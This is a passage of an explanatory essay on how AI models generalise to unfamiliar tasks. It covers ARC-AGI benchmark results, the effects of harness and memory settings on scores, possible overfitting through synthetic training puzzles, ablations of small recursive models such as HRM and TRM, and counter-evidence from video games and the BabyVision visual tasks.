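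The case for supplying assumptions through data is strongest when a person can write a program that generates the tasks. They can include episodes of many lengths if they know that length matters, or shuffle words if they know that the words are interchangeable. The limit on counting shows that even then a network may learn only an approximate rule. The small gain on English shows that a bias learned from artificial tasks can be much less useful when the real task looks very different.

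Where nobody can write a program to generate the tasks, as with styles of picture or differences between hospitals, the tasks have to come from the real world. Each hospital then counts as one example of a task, however many patients it treats, so a million scans from five hospitals give a network many examples of disease but only five of how hospitals differ.

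## Why do the largest models now solve some unfamiliar tasks?

Lake and Baroni's network could learn an invented language from a few examples because it had practised on thousands of other languages from the same generator. The ARC-AGI tests also give a few examples followed by a new question, but their designers try to make every task unlike anything a model could have practised on. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the original test stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Large models have since scored nearly perfectly on two successors designed to be harder.

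### Puzzles and games that are meant to be new

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules that take several steps. People take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 task.

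ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and must find out by trial what the moves do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives several reasons for treating the games as new. The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. They also checked whether games were too similar to each other. Two games probably were if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

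ARC-AGI-3 games combine rules and goals in ways that are new to a large model, but they rely on objects, symmetry, gravity and other concepts that appear often in its training data. A game is therefore more like the blue cube than like a number far outside the training range.

The scoring is stricter than a simple count of games won. If a strong human player completes a level in $h$ moves and the model takes $a$ moves, the model's score for that level is

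$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean slow play as well as failure. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games also needs some care, because it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

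### How far the scores rose

The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on private tasks. The table gives some of its results for general-purpose models run without software built specially for the tests.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% |
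| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

Astra also has a much higher score, 99.9%, which depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

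On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a very large jump between two models from one company. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses.

### Had the models practised after all?

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers have, in a sense, overfitted the two older tests. This can happen without anyone seeing the private puzzles. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, a private puzzle will usually resemble one of them, and the model no longer has to adapt much.

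The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the meaning of the numbers. The model's reasoning still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online for years. It doesn't show how much practice the model had or how much the practice helped. ARC Prize (2025) says it doesn't know precisely how much this kind of overfitting contributes, or whether companies do it on purpose.

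The rise on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore partly reflect wider coverage in the training data, much as CLIP's success with sketches did. ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for because its private games differ from the public ones, but a company could still generate thousands of vaguely similar games to train on. Although the official leaderboard is meant for systems without such preparation, outsiders can't check this for a closed model because they can't see its training data. Astra's result is strong evidence that a large model can work out the rules of a game it has never played, but weaker evidence that it could do so without having trained on anything similar.

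### What caused the gains in commercial models?

Five things might have changed between a model that fails these tests and one that passes: the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on similar tasks, the computation the model uses while it answers, the software around it, and its architecture. Outsiders can test the effects of computation and software by varying them while keeping a commercial model fixed. They can't isolate the effects of the other three, because they can't retrain the model and companies rarely disclose enough about how they trained it. When OpenAI announced Astra, for example, it credited years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

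Pretraining alone evidently isn't enough, though the evidence is indirect. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in data and size. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Pretraining may still be necessary, since reasoning models start from pretrained ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks reasoning models work reliably only where pretraining covers the subject well and answers can be checked exactly.

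ARC Prize's tests of Astra vary both the harness and the amount of reasoning. The table shows its ARC-AGI-3 scores on the private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and even without extra reasoning the model beat the best score on the standard harness by 34 points. On the standard harness, extra reasoning before each move may mostly have made up for lost memory.

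In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings that had caused the model to lose earlier information. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model also produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this result.

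Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on the standard harness, and better memory doesn't explain the gap. Something about the model itself improved, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was the data, the training or the architecture.

The software used with a model can also contain the solution, which makes a high score less informative. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games that the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The model could evidently play the first game when it had a suitable strategy for handling information, but that strategy did not help with the second. Something similar may be true of a refinement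 program from the company Poetiq, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The program also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, so the higher score came with more computation as well as better software.

Astra used its memory to keep notes on each game in a kind of algebra that it made up as it went along, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should follow in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that has written down a rule can apply it exactly to positions it has never seen, and can correct the rule when a prediction fails. The rule doesn't have to be in the network's weights beforehand, as it would have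 had to be for Rocha and colleagues' examples. But the model must be good at proposing rules, and that ability came from somewhere in its training.

This approach doesn't need the largest models. A small language model won a mid-2026 prize for open ARC-AGI-3 systems (ARC Prize, 2026). It treats each game as a programming problem and plays by writing and running Python.

### Two small models that researchers could take apart

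Researchers can remove one part of an open model at a time and measure how much its performance drops. The best-studied cases are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which both apply the same small network repeatedly.

Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published HRM in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's, and Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In its brain-inspired design, a slow module plans while a fast one works out details, and an outer loop feeds the result back in for refinement. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* measured 32% on private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, then examined what produced the score.

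*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM to a single two-layer network called TRM. TRM keeps a proposed answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the model's performance. The table combines its results with ARC Prize's analysis of HRM, all on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

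| Model | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size | About 5 points lower |
| HRM | Train with one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| HRM | Leave out 560 training tasks that are not part of the evaluation | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| TRM | Answer once instead of voting over 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle | Falls from 40% to 29.25% |
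| TRM | Stop after the first of four recursion steps | Falls from about 40% to 38.25% |
| TRM | Give the network the wrong puzzle label | Falls from 40% to 0% |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. HRM also used more computation than the transformer that replaced it, which may explain part of the remaining 5-point difference. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly reports that HRM's gains may come mostly from recurrence.

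The refinement loop mattered much more, but mainly during training. When ARC Prize trained HRM with up to 16 rounds of refinement and allowed it only one at test time, it still scored over 15 points higher than a version trained without refinement. TRM also reached most of its accuracy after one step, and running it for longer than in training didn't help. Repetition seems to have taught the network to make a better first attempt at these puzzles, whereas Kohli and colleagues' looped networks needed extra loops to follow longer chains of facts.

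For each question, HRM and TRM receive a grid and a label for the puzzle, without the worked examples. They must already have learned what the label stands for by training on that puzzle's examples. This is fair, because the answers to the test questions stay hidden, but it means that the rule is in the training data and only the test grid is new. Anyone who wants to use either model on another puzzle has to train it again first.

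A model can solve some puzzles by learning only from each puzzle's own examples. CompressARC, another entry in the 2025 competition, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle to find the shortest description of its examples. According to ARC Prize, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each. Its preference for short descriptions is an inductive bias that people chose, and it let the model solve these tasks without data from any others.

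Architecture did make a large difference on another puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested variants of TRM on difficult Sudokus, with 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing. The full model solved 87.4%, against 55.0% for HRM. Using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation similar, lowered TRM's score to 79.5%. Letting the training signal pass back through only the last step of each recursion lowered it to 56.5%. However, these results don't necessarily carry over to ARC. Using attention to mix information between cells reduced the Sudoku score to 74.7%, yet the ARC version of TRM uses attention.

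It is also unclear which part of TRM's design accounts for its performance. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaced its two sets of numbers with one. Earlier attempts had lowered the Sudoku score by 15.5 points, apparently because the network memorised its training puzzles. Glass and colleagues avoided this loss by making some of the numbers change quickly and others slowly, and reading the answer only from the slow ones. Their model beat TRM's published results by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. A separate set of numbers for the answer was therefore unnecessary, but it may be useful for some of the numbers to change slowly.

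*RoSeViT* (2026) separates the sources of a different small model's gains. On ARC-AGI-1, its new architecture added 2.1 points, repeated computation added 1.4, and combining several predictions added 3.8. On ARC-AGI-2, which the training data did not cover, the architecture by itself gave no advantage. The score depended on how much the researchers let the model adapt to each puzzle at test time.

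These experiments explain the small models' results much better than the large models'. TRM scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with Sol's 92.5%, so refinement and voting alone probably don't explain how commercial models rose from 3.0% to 92.5%. The best open entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private tasks. It combined artificial puzzles with further training at test time, using a language model with 4 billion parameters. This suggests wider coverage and size helped, but its designers changed too many things at once to tell by how much.

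### Seven million small programs

To test whether a model's success on new tasks depends on their resemblance to old ones, we need to know exactly what the model has seen. For this reason, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed nearly every program of a simple kind, about 7 million different programs in total. Each program turns a number $x$ into another number using up to six operations, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from a program and had to write one that produced the same results.

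The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways, by the structure of their code and by the shape of their graphs. They then chose a million training programs in three ways and tested each model on programs chosen in each of those ways. The table gives the percentage of programs that a model got right on its first attempt.

| Training programs chosen for | Test: varied in both | Test: varied behaviour | Test: varied structure |
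|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Variety of behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Variety of structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

For the same number of training programs, results were steadiest when the programs varied in both structure and behaviour. The model with the best in-distribution score lost two-thirds of its accuracy out of distribution, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen a model that generalised poorly.

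These tests changed how common different programs were but stayed within the region that training could reach. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the collection and tested it on the outer 20%. When the outer programs had unfamiliar behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% in both regions. When they had unfamiliar structure, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The model could combine familiar pieces of code to produce an unfamiliar curve, but was worse at writing code with an unfamiliar structure.

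Larger models did better everywhere, at a price. The score $s$ rose with the amount of computation $C$ roughly as

$$s = a + b \log C$$

so each doubling added the same number of points. For unfamiliar structures, the gap between the two regions grew wider as the models grew. Voigt and colleagues call this a fundamental bottleneck of the architecture. That goes further than their evidence, since they tested only one kind of architecture, with between two and eight layers.

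Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. When the test programs came from a different distribution, those the models solved were on average closer to the training set than those they failed. They suggest that large models may often score well on programming tests for the same reason, because a training set the size of the internet contains something close to almost any test problem. The pattern is only a correlation, and distant programs might also be harder for other reasons. For the model with the most varied training data, solved and failed programs were about equally close to the training set.

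The models in this study had to write the program at once, without the reasoning that seems to have mattered most on ARC-AGI. A limited form of search still helped a great deal. With ten attempts instead of one, the model with the most varied training data found a correct program in 47.1% of cases on its own kind of test, up from 19.3%. A user wouldn't need to know the answer to pick out the correct program, because a computer can run each attempt and compare the results with the given pairs.

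### Unfamiliar video games and tasks for toddlers

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that AI remains poor at learning new games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that if an LLM is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They attribute people's advantage to years of experience with objects and with more abstract ideas from everyday life that games use. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error could need about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually master even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

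The article's claim no longer holds when stated that broadly, because Astra has since solved nearly all the private ARC-AGI-3 games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once models could finish the games. People still cost much less, at about $13 per game before bonuses, compared with about $475 per game for Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness.

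OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in the commercial video game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model may well have read a lot about the original. Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test, in which a model would have to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on them, in about the time a person would need. ARC-AGI-3 is far less demanding than this. Its games wait for the player to move, offer only a few actions and have fixed rules with a definite end. ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't make it a general intelligence.

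The other main contrary evidence comes from visual tasks for small children. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a tangle, spotting the odd one out among similar patterns, and counting blocks in a pile. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On a smaller version that 80 children also took, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind typical six-year-olds. The best model at counting blocks was right 20.5% of the time.

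BabyVision attributes these models' failures to the way they turn a picture into something like language before reasoning about it. Words can convey "a red car on a road" with little loss, but not the exact curve of an edge. If this is correct, more pictures of the same kind might not help much, and a design that keeps the visual information throughout could do better. The paper did not test this by changing a model's design. It tested image generators, which could answer by drawing, but the best of these scored 18.3% on a related set of tasks and failed every maze.

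These scores date from January 2026 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced, so they don't measure how well Astra interprets images. AI systems were also scoring zero on ARC-AGI-3 when The Decoder published its article. Astra has since succeeded on that benchmark, but this doesn't show that the visual problem has gone away, because the ARC-AGI-3 harness describes each position as text, cell by cell. The model can look up the colour of any cell without interpreting an image.
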